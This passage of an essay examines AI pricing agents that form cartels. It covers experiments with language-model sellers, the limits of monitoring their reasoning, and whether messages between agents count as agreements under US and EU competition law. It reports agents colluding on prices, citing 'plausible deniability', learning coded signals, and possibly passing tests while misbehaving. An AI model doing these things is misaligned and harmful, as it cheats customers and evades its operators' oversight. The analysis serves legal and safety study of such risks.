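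An agent can describe its intentions openly and still be wrong about what drives its prices, while another can reason accurately and keep prices high. A regulator who searched only for inaccurate explanations would not have flagged GPT-5. Lee and Park's results support their conclusion that monitoring the reasoning is not enough by itself. Their subtitle goes further, saying that such monitoring "cannot detect collusion", but they accept that a regulator could have recognised Sonnet's coordination by reading what it wrote.

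Their measures also have weaknesses. The statistical test checks whether past changes in one quantity help predict another, so it can detect little when two sellers hold a steady cartel price, even if each would respond at once to a cut. The test of intentions counts a price as cooperative only if it is clearly above the rival's last one, so sellers that match each other at the cartel price count as neutral. Forcing one seller to cut its price and seeing how the other responds would avoid both problems.

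Other experiments confirm that agents' written plans don't reliably predict their actions. Several of Tran and Yu's pricing agents wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes "collusion on paper", in which agents write messages planning to collude but often act otherwise.

An experimenter can test an agent's stated reason in much the same way as a message. Fish and colleagues planted text in their agents' written reasoning, a method they call implantation, and used the effect on prices to show a link between what the agents wrote and did. One could also remove a reference to a rival's email from an agent's notes and see whether the agent's price changed. Without such a test, the notes are mainly useful for deciding what to investigate. Ren and colleagues likewise rank an agent's own explanation last as evidence,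 below logs, repeat runs and records from outside the firm.

### Which experiments meet these tests

The experiments covered so far vary widely in what they can establish about messages.

| Experiment | Comparison without messages | Swapped or planted messages | Forced deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca and Normann's students | Yes | No | No |
| Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners | No messages to compare | No | Yes |
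| Crandall and colleagues' S# algorithm | Yes | No | No |
| Wu and colleagues' GPT-4 sellers | Yes | No | No |
| The auction with 13 models | No | No | No |
| Vending-Bench Arena | No | No | No |
| Tran and Yu's traders | Yes, in separate runs | No | Yes |

The simple signalling games from the third section need fewer controls. In the demand game, the receiver has no information except the sender's message, so if the receiver does better than it could by guessing, the message must have both carried information and influenced the order. The same reasoning doesn't work for pricing experiments, because sellers can also learn from prices, sales and profits.

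The comparisons of talk with silence, both among students and with S#, are good evidence that being able to talk increased cooperation, but they do not isolate the effect of particular messages. The evidence from GPT-4 sellers is similar but comes from far fewer runs. None of these experiments tested enforcement by making someone break the agreement, although some students in Fonseca and Normann's markets broke it on their own.

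Vending-Bench Arena has none of these controls, but the details of a message can sometimes provide some of the missing evidence. The agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol charged exactly one cent less than the agreed minimum, which is hard to explain unless it expected its rivals to keep to the agreement. This suggests that the emails influenced at least Sol's pricing, but not that they raised the prices customers paid.

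## Do messages between agents count as an agreement between firms?

Sol's rivals agreed to charge at least $2.15, and Sol charged $2.14. In a real market, a competition authority might not have to find out whether the emails raised anyone's prices, because firms that agree on prices usually break the law even if the agreement fails. High prices alone are usually legal, so the case would depend on whether the firms agreed, or at least coordinated through some kind of contact. It is unclear whether two agents can do that on behalf of their operators when nobody at either firm knows about it.

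### Why contact matters

A firm cannot be expected to ignore a rival's price when setting its own. Courts therefore let firms watch and react to one another, even if prices end up as high as a cartel's. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) gives the classic example of a gas station that copies the prices of the station across the street without communicating with it. In 1993 the US Supreme Court called tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful".

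Some scholars think this is a mistake. A cartel lasts only as long as each member finds it profitable, because no court will enforce it. The same is true of firms that keep prices high without speaking. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow therefore argues that the law should prohibit collusive prices however firms reach them. He points out that stealing an apple is illegal even though it can also be in the thief's interest.

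Thomas (2022), in *Autonomization and Antitrust*, replies that a firm may not know how to avoid a collusive price, whereas everybody knows how not to steal an apple. If the firm can't tell whether collusion would lead to a price of €4 or €5, it doesn't know whether charging €4 is legal. Richard Posner, an American judge and scholar, once wanted to punish tacit collusion like explicit collusion but later changed his mind.

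A ban on contact is easier to obey, because a firm can tell its staff not to discuss prices with competitors. It also targets contact itself, which made a large difference to prices among the students in Fonseca and Normann's experiment.

Both reasons are weaker for agents, because a firm may not know what its agent writes, and the GPT-4 sellers in Han and colleagues' study gained most of the benefit of a cartel without talking.

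### The American test

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade. Courts read these terms as a single requirement, an agreement, which need not be written or binding. The Supreme Court has described an agreement as "a meeting of minds" and "a conscious commitment to a common scheme". If a plaintiff proves that competitors agreed on prices, courts do not normally ask whether the prices were reasonable or the agreement worked.

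An exchange of emails can prove an agreement directly. Without such evidence, a plaintiff usually starts from parallel conduct, such as several firms raising prices by the same amount in the same week. That isn't enough by itself, so the plaintiff needs more evidence, which American lawyers call "plus factors". Common ones are a strong motive to collude, unusual contacts between the firms, and conduct that would have hurt a firm if its rivals had not done the same.

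The last of these may be unreliable for agents. A seller that raises its price alone seems to act against its own interest unless its rivals have promised to follow. But the Gemini sellers in *Who Leads and Who Collects* opened at a very high price without any such promise.

One firm's message can be enough to establish an agreement if other firms act on it. *Do Algorithms Communicate With Each Other* (Jedlickova, 2021) cites several American cases of this kind. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight in each letter, and demanded that they impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed the demand with each other, but the Supreme Court found a conspiracy because each distributor knew the others had received it and they went along with it. In *Foley* (1979), an estate agent told competitors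 at a dinner that his firm was raising its commission from 6% to 7%. Other firms later did the same, and an appeals court upheld the convictions.

If a rival turns the proposal down, there is no agreement, and section 1 does not cover attempts. But the Federal Trade Commission has used its separate power over "unfair methods of competition" against firms that only invited a rival to collude. In a real market, the operator of an agent that sent invitations like those GPT-5.5 ignored or rejected could therefore still face action from the Commission.

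### The European test

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements, decisions by trade associations, and concerted practices. An agreement requires firms to express a common intention. A concerted practice exists when firms, without reaching an actual agreement, "knowingly" substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition. Firms may adapt intelligently to what their rivals do or are likely to do, but any direct or indirect contact whose aim or effect is to distort normal competition is prohibited if it reveals their plans or influences a rival's conduct.

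The European Court of Justice's *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009) shows how little contact can be enough. In June 2001, representatives of the five companies with mobile networks in the Netherlands met and discussed, among other things, cutting the standard payments to dealers who signed up subscribers. Confidential information came up at the meeting. The Dutch competition authority fined the companies. A Dutch court hearing the appeal asked the European Court whether a single meeting could be enough, and whether it mattered that the companies had discussed dealers' pay instead of consumer prices.

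The Court answered that one meeting can be enough, particularly if the firms want to coordinate a single change. An exchange of information has an anticompetitive object if it can remove uncertainty about the timing, extent and details of what a firm is about to do. The authority then does not have to show that consumers paid more. The Court left it to the Dutch judges to decide whether this meeting had removed such uncertainty. By the same standard, one email in which an agent announces when and by how much it will raise its price could be enough.

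In principle, a concerted practice also requires that the firms act in the market after their contact, and that the contact influences what they do. But the Court presumes that a firm that stays in the market takes account of what it has learned from its competitors, unless the firm proves otherwise.

Researchers have to show that messages influenced what agents did. Lowe and colleagues tested whether agents acted on messages and often found that they did not. An authority that has proved contact can instead presume that it influenced the firms and leave them to disprove it. A firm might try to do so by replaying the market with different emails from its rival and showing that its own agent's prices stayed the same.

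### A message in a shared mailbox

The *Eturas* case is the closest European precedent for AI agents that exchange messages through a shared system. Lithuanian travel agencies sold holidays through a common booking system called E-TURAS, according to the judgment reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*. Each agency had a mailbox in the system. At 12:20 pm on 27 August 2009, the system's administrator messaged at least two agencies, saying that online discounts would be limited to 3% from 2 pm that day. The administrator wrote that the limit would help to "normalise the conditions of competition". Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

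The Lithuanian competition authority found that 30 agencies had taken part in a concerted practice. It reasoned that agencies that had not objected could assume the others would apply the limit too. Some agencies replied that they had never received or read the message. Others had sold nothing through the system during the period.

In 2016 the European Court ruled that an authority cannot infer that an agency knew about the message just because the administrator had sent it. The law firm Willkie explains in *the court rules on the burden of proof* (2016) that this would violate the presumption of innocence. If other objective and consistent evidence also suggests that the agency knew, a court may presume that it did, but must let the agency rebut this. According to Cooley's *European Court Provides Guidance on Application of Antitrust Rules to IT Platforms* (2016), an agency could rebut the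 presumption by showing that it had not received the message, or had not looked at that part of the system until some time later.

If an agency did know, a court could presume that it had taken part unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the practice to the authorities, or had other evidence to the contrary, such as a record of systematically giving discounts above the limit.

### A plain message that no human reads

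Suppose two language-model agents sell in Han and colleagues' market, where the competitive price is 6 and the cartel price is 8. Agent A writes to agent B, "let us both charge 8". B agrees, and both charge 8. Each operator has told its agent only to maximise profit, and no human reads the messages.

The argument for treating the message as a concerted practice is that it privately tells a competitor about a future price and is of no use to customers, which is what Article 101 is meant to prevent. In *Algorithms and Competition* (2019), the French and German competition authorities (the Autorité de la concurrence and the Bundeskartellamt) considered the case where algorithms whose workings are hard to interpret find a way to exchange sensitive information. They wrote that the requirement of communication "would clearly be met", though they did not know whether such an exchange would ever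 happen.

Jedlickova goes further and argues that it makes no sense to deny that algorithms communicate just because no human is directly involved. Part of the argument rests on dictionary definitions, which are a weak basis for liability. One defines communication as an exchange of information between "individuals", a word that need not mean humans. The stronger argument is that a message removes uncertainty about a competitor's plans whoever writes it. But this shows only that the agents communicated, which Jedlickova describes as the first essential step towards proving collusion.

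Thomas points out that EU law treats a firm as knowing what the people who represent it know. If none of them knew about the messages, it is hard to say that the firm "knowingly" replaced competition with cooperation. Thomas also doubts that asking whether the algorithm acted knowingly would help, because the word was meant for human minds. Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, two other legal scholars, have also warned that collusion between learning machines could escape the prohibition for lack of evidence of an agreement or intent.

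Those warnings were mainly about programs like Q-learners, which leave only prices and a table of numbers. Language-model agents can leave an offer, an acceptance and a written reason for each, such as the "plausible deniability" that the Andon Labs agent mentioned. A court could use these records to distinguish cooperation from adaptation without having to determine what happens inside a model. But the records would not show that anyone at the firm knew about the cooperation.

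Both sides could cite *Eturas*. An authority could argue that the travel agencies' best defence was that nobody had opened the message, whereas here the AI agent opened the message it received and replied. The operators could answer that awareness matters because only a firm that knows about a proposal can object to it or report it. The Court didn't have to choose between these readings, because the dispute was about what people at the travel agencies had known.

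The operators' reading would, awkwardly, make a firm that never checked its agent's emails safer than one that checked them and found a proposal. Checking might also be easy, since a search for the word "price" would probably find this proposal. The 2019 paper by the French and German authorities notes that competitors can be responsible for anticompetitive acts by a third party that supplies their algorithms if they could reasonably have foreseen those acts. If a court took the same approach to agents, an operator would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen a cartel as reports of agents forming them accumulated.

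Under American law, the emails would be unusually good evidence if a court treated the agents' acts as their operators' own. They contain an offer and an acceptance, so a plaintiff would hardly need plus factors. If the court didn't attribute the agents' acts to their operators, the plaintiff could show only that two firms charged the same price. A criminal conviction would be harder to obtain than a civil judgment, because the Supreme Court has required proof of intent in criminal antitrust cases since 1978. Thomas notes that in Europe, too, a fine or damages would require negligence or intent, but suggests that an authority could still order the firms to change their agents or stop using them.

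An operator can still be liable when its agent breaks its promise. In a real market, Sol's undercutting would not have undone the agreement. It also would have done little to rebut the presumption that Sol had used what it learned, because its price was so close to the agreed minimum. An agency that kept giving 10% discounts despite a 3% limit could rebut that presumption much more easily.

### A code that no human can read

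Now suppose the two agents are reinforcement learners that can send each other any of four symbols with no preset meaning. By the end of training, A sends symbol 3 whenever it is about to charge 8, and B responds by charging 8 too. So far, learners seem to have developed such codes only in simpler games.

Using coded messages doesn't normally make collusion legal. If two managers agreed that a red tie meant a price of 8, a court would readily call this communication. The French and German authorities wrote that masked messages between algorithms could likewise raise concerns under Article 101, and gave the coded bids in the US spectrum auction as a human example. Jedlickova also treats codes as communication when algorithms learn them for themselves.

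The argument against counting these messages as an agreement is that the learners, unlike managers who use a code, have not first agreed on what the symbols mean. B can learn that a high price is profitable after symbol 3 without representing the symbol as a promise, or even as something a competitor sent. The receiver in the rock-paper-scissors experiment by Schlechtinger and colleagues likewise had no indication of what its extra input meant.

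It may also be impossible to say when the agents agreed. In their later study of pricing agents, Schlechtinger and colleagues point out that investigators can usually trace human collusion to particular acts, such as a meeting, whereas algorithmic collusion develops over long phases of learning. A code might emerge over thousands of rounds, none of which contains an offer or an acceptance. This is a serious problem for the American test, which looks for a meeting of minds, but a less serious one for the European test, which does not require an agreement.

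Awareness is harder to prove than in the first case, because an employee who read every message would see only a list of symbols. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) warns that when agents communicate through non-human channels, collusion may be hard to notice, let alone classify as tacit or explicit.

Investigators could still measure what the symbols reveal. Suppose A charges 8 on half of all days and 6 on the rest, in no predictable order, but charges 8 on 95 of every 100 days on which it sends symbol 3. Seeing symbol 3 would then raise someone's chance of guessing A's price correctly from 50% to 95%. The symbol can, in the words of *T-Mobile*, remove uncertainty about a competitor's intended conduct.

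This would not prove that B used the symbol, as the example of busy and quiet days showed. If B ignored it, a court that applied the presumption would wrongly find that the messages had influenced B's price. B's operator could rebut the presumption by showing that shuffling the messages did not change B's prices. When the messages are in code, there is a good argument for making the authority run that test instead, because the presumption fits people who understand what they are told much better than a network that may never have learned to use the messages.

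The channel itself might be the best evidence of an agreement. An agent needs email to deal with suppliers, so its operator has an innocent reason for providing it. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for a private line on which a competitor's pricing agent can send unexplained symbols. If the two firms set up the line together, they have been in contact themselves. The French and German authorities similarly suggest that if competitors tested their pricing algorithms against each other in a shared simulation during training, this might already be direct communication between the firms. The hardest case would therefore be one in which a platform or a common supplier had connected the agents without either operator knowing.

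Jedlickova warns that if the law treats exchanges between algorithms as communication, developers may have more reason to design algorithms that hide those exchanges. This is a reason to check whether agents have channels for communicating, as well as to read the messages they send.

### Prices that match without any message

In the third case, the agents see each other's posted prices but send no messages, and both settle at 7. This is usually legal under current law. The French and German authorities wrote that an algorithm that only observes and reacts to competitors' public behaviour would usually count as adapting intelligently to the market. They took this view even of algorithms that learn, through repeated interaction, to "decode" each other and predict each other's reactions. The German authority repeated in its contribution to the OECD's *Algorithmic competition* (2023) that a violation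 requires some kind of communication between the firms.

Matching prices can still be evidence of a concerted practice, but since the *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993, the European Court has accepted parallel conduct as proof only when coordination is the one plausible explanation. With agents, there will often be other plausible explanations, such as both running on the same model.

Schlechtinger and colleagues question whether the law should keep requiring contact. People who want to collude need some contact to trust one another, but a learning agent may gain the same confidence from thousands of past rounds, so the requirement could miss such agents. They also ask whether the agents' rewards could count as a channel of communication, since each agent's profit depends on what its competitors charge. They rightly reject this idea, because every firm is allowed to know its own profit and draw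 conclusions from it. Their experiment gives little support to their doubts about requiring contact, since some of its high prices were probably not collusive.

Agents might also divide a market without communicating. In *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (2025), the software engineers Nikhil Jain and Meghana Kiran had two Gemini agents decide how much to produce of two products. The agents saw past prices and quantities but could not exchange messages. Each specialised in a different product within two rounds when the prompt was about efficiency, but they specialised only partly, and took five rounds to do so, when it was about dominating the competition.

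Jain and Kiran conclude that neutral wording can speed up collusion, but they report only ten rounds with each prompt, and the difference could be due to chance. A firm may also specialise without colluding, simply because it earns more on one product. If each agent decided from public data alone, neither operator would have broken current law.

The line is less clear when a price, or an announcement about one, seems aimed at competitors. In 1972 the European Court held that dye manufacturers had removed uncertainty about one another's plans by announcing price increases in advance. In 2016 the European Commission raised similar concerns about container shipping companies, which were announcing increases before customers were ready to book. The companies changed their announcements, and the Commission closed the case without finding an infringement. The US government had objected to the airlines'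 advance fare filings for a similar reason.

Agents could do this much faster. The French and German authorities discuss an algorithm that changes its price for a moment in the middle of the night. It might be signalling to competitors, or testing a price while few sales are at risk. The timing could count against the firm, since few customers would see the price, but the authorities think the answer would depend on the facts of each case.

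Jedlickova would treat an algorithm that predicts a competitor's next price from public data as acting alone. But Jedlickova argues that reading the competitor's pricing rules directly is a form of communication, even if only one side discloses anything. The equivalent for language-model agents would be an operator letting competitors read its agent's instructions, such as an instruction to match every price cut.

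### Judging the signal instead of the mind

Thomas proposes a test that would avoid most questions about what an agent or its operator knew. A court would ask whether information that the firms or their algorithms released did consumers more harm than good, by comparing the actual market with the same market without that information. A firm could comply by not releasing harmful information, so it would not have to guess which price was collusive.

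This would make the first two cases fairly simple. Neither the email nor the symbol gives customers anything useful, so either one does net harm if it raises prices. The third case would usually remain legal, since customers need to see prices even if competitors can see them too. Thomas mentions a taxi app in Luxembourg that used an algorithm to set fares for competing taxis. The national authority exempted the app in 2018 because customers gained more from the better service than they lost from the common fares.

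Researchers can already make this comparison in simulations, but it is harder in real markets because investigators cannot rerun the past with the channel closed, and an agent tested afterwards may not behave as it did before. Thomas acknowledges that no court has adopted the test and proposes it only as an addition to the existing rules.

Others would change the law more. Harrington, for instance, has proposed prohibiting pricing algorithms that have certain properties, whether or not the firms communicate.

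### The law in December 2026

Legislators, authorities and courts have dealt with pricing algorithms several times since the Franco-German paper. Most of the recent cases involve competitors that use the same software.

| Development | What it did | What connected the competitors |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines on horizontal cooperation, 2023 | Explained how the Commission applies Article 101, including to algorithms | Any exchange of sensitive information |
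| *Gibson v. Cendyn*, US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, August 2025 | Upheld the dismissal of a claim against Las Vegas hotels and their software supplier | The same pricing software |
| US Department of Justice settlement with RealPage, proposed in November 2025 | Limited the use of landlords' private data in rent-setting software | The same software and pooled data |
| California's AB 325, in force since January 2026 | Restricted "common pricing algorithms" and made cartel claims easier to bring | A pricing algorithm that two or more firms use |

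The European guidelines come closest to covering agents that write to each other. They presume that a firm which receives sensitive information from a competitor accepts it and adapts to it, unless the firm clearly objects or reports it. This applies whether the information arrives in a meeting, electronically or as input to an algorithmic tool, so it would seem to cover an email from a rival's agent. The guidelines also reject the defence that an algorithm set the price. However, they do not discuss agents that start such exchanges themselves, and they do not bind the courts.

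In *Gibson*, hotel guests argued that the hotels' licences for the software restrained trade because the software recommended prices that the hotels often followed. The appeals court disagreed because the licences did not require the hotels to follow the recommendations or otherwise limit how they set prices. The guests had also claimed that the hotels conspired with one another, but a lower court dismissed that claim and the guests did not appeal the dismissal. The ruling therefore doesn't establish how a court would decide a case in which the hotels' software had exchanged promises.

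The Department of Justice accused RealPage of letting landlords share private data on rents and align their prices. Under the proposed settlement, the software may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, and may train on such data only if it is at least a year old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. These terms deal with information that passes through a central supplier, so they would not restrict two landlords' agents that emailed each other directly.

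In March 2024, according to Jain and Kiran, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission told a court that hotels "cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust laws". That statement also concerned competitors that used the same pricing software.

California's law might apply to some agents. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any methodology that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price. If two sellers' agents ran on the same language model and took account of each other's prices, a plaintiff could argue that the model was such an algorithm. But using one is illegal only as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or if someone coerces another firm into adopting the recommended price. Without coercion, the plaintiff would still have to show that the agents' emails amounted to an agreement between the firms.

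The law's other main change applies to cartel claims in general. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* describes it as protecting plaintiffs who have no direct evidence of a conspiracy. Plaintiffs must still make an agreement plausible, but they no longer have to include facts in their complaint that tend to rule out independent action. This could matter a good deal in cases involving agents, because a customer who suspects collusion will rarely have seen the agents' messages. Once the case goes ahead, the plaintiff can demand the firms' records, including their agents' emails.

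No court appears to have decided a case in which agents communicated without human involvement. Thomas notes that in the best-known early cases about algorithms, the people involved knew or should have known about the restriction of competition. In 2015, for example, the US Department of Justice charged David Topkins, who had agreed with other poster sellers to fix prices on Amazon and had then written software to set prices according to the agreement.

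## Who should answer for it: operator, developer or platform?

David Topkins was clearly responsible for fixing prices because he agreed to do it and then wrote the software that did it. Responsibility is harder to assign when the agents reach the agreement themselves. Suppose the two sellers from the first section are shops that sell the same kettle in an online marketplace, where the competitive price is $40 and the cartel price is $46. Each owner rents an agent from a developer and tells it to maximise profit. The marketplace runs a chat for sellers' agents, mainly so that shops can share deliveries, and neither owner reads it. A's agent proposes $46 in the chat, B's agent accepts, and both charge that price for months.

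Suppose that customers paid more because of the messages, and that a court would find an illegal agreement if the shop owners had written them themselves. The shops, the developer and the marketplace all contributed to the harm. Which of them is legally responsible depends on what else a court has to find.

### Intent, knowledge and care

A court that required intent would find none here, because the owners wanted profit, the developer wanted a capable agent, and the marketplace wanted cheaper deliveries. It would be different if an owner had told the agent to reach an agreement with the other kettle shop.

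Knowledge is easier to prove. An owner who read in the agent's weekly summary that it was "holding $46 with shop B", and left the agent running, would know enough to be held responsible. But a rule based on knowledge alone rewards an owner who never opens the summary.

Foreseeability depends on what a reasonable person in the same position would have expected, so it differs between the parties. A developer whose model has formed cartels in published tests has good reason to expect that it could form another. A large marketplace can read the same tests, but the owner of a kettle shop may never have heard of them.

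Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable precautions against a foreseeable harm. If the owner could have limited the chat to deliveries by changing one setting, leaving it open looks careless. If no such setting existed, the owner is less responsible and the marketplace is more responsible.

Under strict liability, none of this matters, and the shops pay because their agents made the agreement. Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* lists strict liability, checks before deployment and compulsory logs as possible responses to the difficulty of proving intent and agreement. Strict liability gives owners a good reason to read the chat. But an owner who took every known precaution may still have to pay, and some small shops might give up agents that would have lowered their prices.

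The choice of ground also affects how large a penalty has to be. According to *Institutional AI*, a penalty deters collusion if

p × S ≥ Δπ

where p is the probability of a sanction, S is what the sanction costs the firm, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. Each shop gains 5 a day from the agreement, going by the table in the first section. If authorities catch and punish one such agreement in ten, the penalty has to be at least 50 for each day it lasted. If they also had to prove intent and managed it in only one case in fifty, the penalty would have to be 250.

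### Where the employee analogy fails

If a salesperson at shop A had agreed on $46, the shop would have to answer for it. EU law makes this automatic, as the law firm Eubelius explains in *An undertaking is not automatically liable for violations of competition law* (2016). In the United States, a company can be criminally responsible even if the employee broke company policy or disobeyed express instructions, according to a 1983 judgment that Harrington (2018) quotes in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*.

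Most of the reasons for this rule apply to AI agents too. The agent pursues the shop's goal under the shop's instructions, and the shop keeps the profit. The owner can restrict the agent or switch it off. It would be odd if a shop could escape responsibility for a message just by having software send it.

The analogy fails where the employee's guilt passes to the firm. The salesperson knowingly agreed to fix a price, but it is doubtful that an agent can knowingly do anything. Harrington drew on a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written instructions for matching Chinese symbols. The person gives correct answers without understanding a word of them. Pricing programs might similarly exchange data and coordinate their prices without understanding that they are restraining competition. An agreement would also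 require each program to understand that the other charges a high price because it expects the same in return. Harrington doubted that any argument that programs understand this would convince a court.

Harrington concluded that collusion between such programs was legal under section 1 of the Sherman Act, but assumed that the programs saw only ordinary market data. Harrington thought programs that coordinated through arbitrary messages unrelated to competition would violate the Act. The kettle shops' chat provides the communication missing from Harrington's case, but it doesn't show whether the agents understood what they wrote.

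A law could avoid that question by treating anything an agent writes to a competitor as if the agent's owner had written it. Such a rule would assign the risk of using agents to their owners, so it would not require a theory of machine understanding.

The analogy also has practical limits. A salesperson may refuse to join a cartel for fear of dismissal or prison, but those risks don't affect an agent's behavior unless its training or instructions make it respond to them. A shop also chooses and trains its own staff, whereas the developer trained this agent and rents it to thousands of shops, perhaps including a competitor.

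### A contractor that worked for three bidders

A rented agent may be more like an outside contractor. The leading European case is *VM Remonts*, which began when a Latvian firm sought legal help with its bid for a public contract. Its lawyers passed the work to a subcontractor that was also preparing bids for two competitors, as Wolters Kluwer describes. The subcontractor used the first firm's prices to set one rival bid 5% lower and the other 5% below that, according to the law firm Noerr. The first firm did not know about this.

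Steptoe reports that a regional court cleared that firm but not the other two. Latvia's Supreme Court then asked the European Court of Justice whether a firm is responsible for a contractor's acts that it neither authorised nor knew about.

In July 2016 the Court ruled that a contractor selling its services independently is a separate firm, so its client is not automatically liable. According to Global Compliance News (2016), the client can still be liable if it directed or controlled the contractor, if it knew about the anticompetitive aim and intended to contribute to it, or if it could foresee what the contractor and the competitors would do and accepted the risk. The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells was less satisfied with the part on foreseeable risk, which is also the hardest to apply to agents.

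The kettle shops' owners did not know about the agreement, so the case against them would rest on control or foreseeability. The argument from control looks strong, since each owner wrote the agent's instructions and could change them at any time. An owner might reply that choosing a goal does not mean directing every message. The court would then have to decide whether a shop owner in 2026 could have foreseen that an agent told to maximise profit would propose a price to a rival.

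The kettle shops also differ from the Latvian firm in that each earned an extra 5 a day, while the firm's contractor used the firm's prices to help two competitors underbid it. Profit is not one of the Court's conditions, but it makes ordering the owners to repay the money easier to justify, even if they were not at fault.

### Profit, training and the channel

The best argument for starting with the operators is that they took the money. They also chose the agents' goal, and its wording can greatly affect prices. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, gave pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers the two prompts from Fish and colleagues' experiment. The collusion index, measured in prices, averaged 0.57 when the prompt told agents not to undermine profitability, but −0.17, slightly below the competitive level, when it mentioned that lower prices sell more.

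The same result can serve as a defence, because nobody could tell from reading the two prompts that one would produce prices more than halfway to the cartel level. Finding out would take an experiment, which a supermarket chain could run but a kettle shop couldn't.

The developer could test for collusion and train against it, because it has the staff and the simulated markets. A change in its training also reaches every shop that uses the model. Harrington quotes Gosselin, Jones and Martin, who argue that software is always a product of its programmers, who can program it to comply with the law. Anthropic's account of why its models formed cartels suggests that training choices affect this behaviour.

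But a developer can't remove a tendency to collude by deleting a line of code. Opus 4.8 still joined cartels after Anthropic changed its training, and it also became easier for dishonest suppliers to exploit. The developer doesn't collect the cartel profit, and it usually can't tell whether $46 is a high price for a kettle. If it has released the model's weights for anyone to download, it may not know who is running the model or how they have changed it. The case against a developer is strongest if it sold the model as a pricing agent after its own tests had shown the model forming cartels.

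Existing law may already cover a similar situation. According to *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024), a third party acts illegally if it coordinates sellers on an algorithm that it knows will lead to prices above the competitive level. This applies to software vendors and to marketplaces that recommend pricing tools.

In the kettle example, the marketplace opened the channel between the agents but recommended nothing, whereas in *Eturas* the system's administrator sent the message about discounts. The marketplace may profit from the agreement if it takes a percentage of each sale. It is also the only party that can see both sides of the conversation without asking anyone. It could keep logs, block proposals about prices, or warn both owners. However, it would have to read private business messages to do so, and the agents might signal through their prices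 instead.

If liability depends on knowledge, a marketplace that monitors its chat could become liable for agreements it finds but fails to stop, so it would be safer not to monitor. One answer is to protect a marketplace or shop that finds an agreement and reports it. Competition authorities already do something similar for cartel members, who can reduce or avoid their fines by confessing. *Mapping Human Anti-Collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* includes such leniency among the methods that authorities might adapt to AI agents.

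Holding the shops responsible first seems most workable, at least for ending the agreement and repaying what they gained. Customers can identify the shops, and the shops have the money. A shop could then recover some of the repayment from a developer that hid bad test results, or from a marketplace that ignored an obvious warning. Fines are harder to justify without some carelessness, especially against a small shop that couldn't test its agent.

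### When both shops rent the same agent

Suppose the two agents are copies of one model. According to a US Department of Justice note that Harrington quotes, competitors that unknowingly buy the same pricing software have not reached an agreement, even if the software aligns their prices. The owners of the kettle shops could use this to defend their choice of agent, but not what the agents then wrote to each other. The developer is in a weaker position, because it knows who its customers are.

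It would be in a much weaker position if it had let the copies pool their memories, or had used one shop's confidential plans to improve its advice to the other, because it would then be doing much the same as the Latvian subcontractor. Sharing a model does not by itself weaken its position, since each copy sees only its own shop's data and whatever arrives in the chat.

There is little evidence that sharing a model makes collusion worse when agents cannot talk. In *Institutional AI*, pairs of firms chose how much of two products to make, and the researchers scored each market from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe). Without rules, pairs running on the same model averaged 2.80 to 3.20, compared with 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs running on different models.

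*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* suggests that other differences between sellers matter more. Two identical agents that aimed for long-term profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. When one of them aimed for short-term profit instead, the markup fell to 10%, and when one had less data about its rival, it fell to 7%. Pairing a larger version of the model with a smaller one only lowered it to 21%. The paper recommends policies that promote algorithmic diversity, but given these results, requiring the shops to use different models might achieve little if both still had the same goal and data.

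A chat could change this, because copies of one model may find it easier to agree on a price. Neither experiment included messages.

### Prohibiting algorithms that collude

These disputes about knowledge and control arise because liability depends on what somebody agreed to. Harrington proposes basing it on what the algorithm does instead. A manager's plan to punish a price cut exists only in the manager's head, so courts look for communication as evidence of it. With a program, the strategy can be read in the code or observed in how the program responds. The law could therefore prohibit pricing algorithms with certain properties, whatever the owner knew or intended.

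Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices. An authority would look for such a strategy by reading the code, or by feeding the program invented market data and recording the prices it sets. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission could bring these cases under its power over unfair methods of competition. The program's owner could run the same test first.

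Researchers would decide which properties to prohibit by running many simulated markets and looking for properties that are common when prices end up high and rare when they end up competitive. They would then ban those properties and run the markets again. Harrington's main candidate is price matching, in which a program copies a rival's price changes exactly. Cartels have often used it, and Harrington knows of no theory in which competing firms do. A competing firm might respond to a rival's 10% price cut by cutting its own price by 5%. Two shops could still charge the same price under this ban, as long as neither ran a program designed to copy the other.

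Tran and Yu's agents show how much such a ban could miss. Of the two small models that held the cartel price, it would catch the one that matched price cuts but not the one that never responded to its rival.

A test can also flag innocent firms. Harrington judges a test by how much more often it flags collusive algorithms than competitive ones. Suppose a test flags 80% of collusive algorithms and 10% of competitive ones, and 50 in every 1,000 algorithms collude. It will flag 40 of those 50, but also 95 of the other 950, so about 70% of the algorithms it flags will be competitive.

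Hartline and colleagues have further objections. Reading a neural network's code reveals little about its behaviour, which Harrington accepts. Feeding the network invented data works better, but nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A firm might also build a program that behaves well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. For language-model agents, the inputs would have to include messages too. An authority could send A's agent a proposal to charge $46 and see what it replies, but the reply might depend on how the proposal was worded.

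### Testing for regret

Hartline and colleagues would instead examine what the algorithm did in the real market. Their test uses regret, which is how much more a seller could have earned by choosing different prices, taking its rivals' prices as given.

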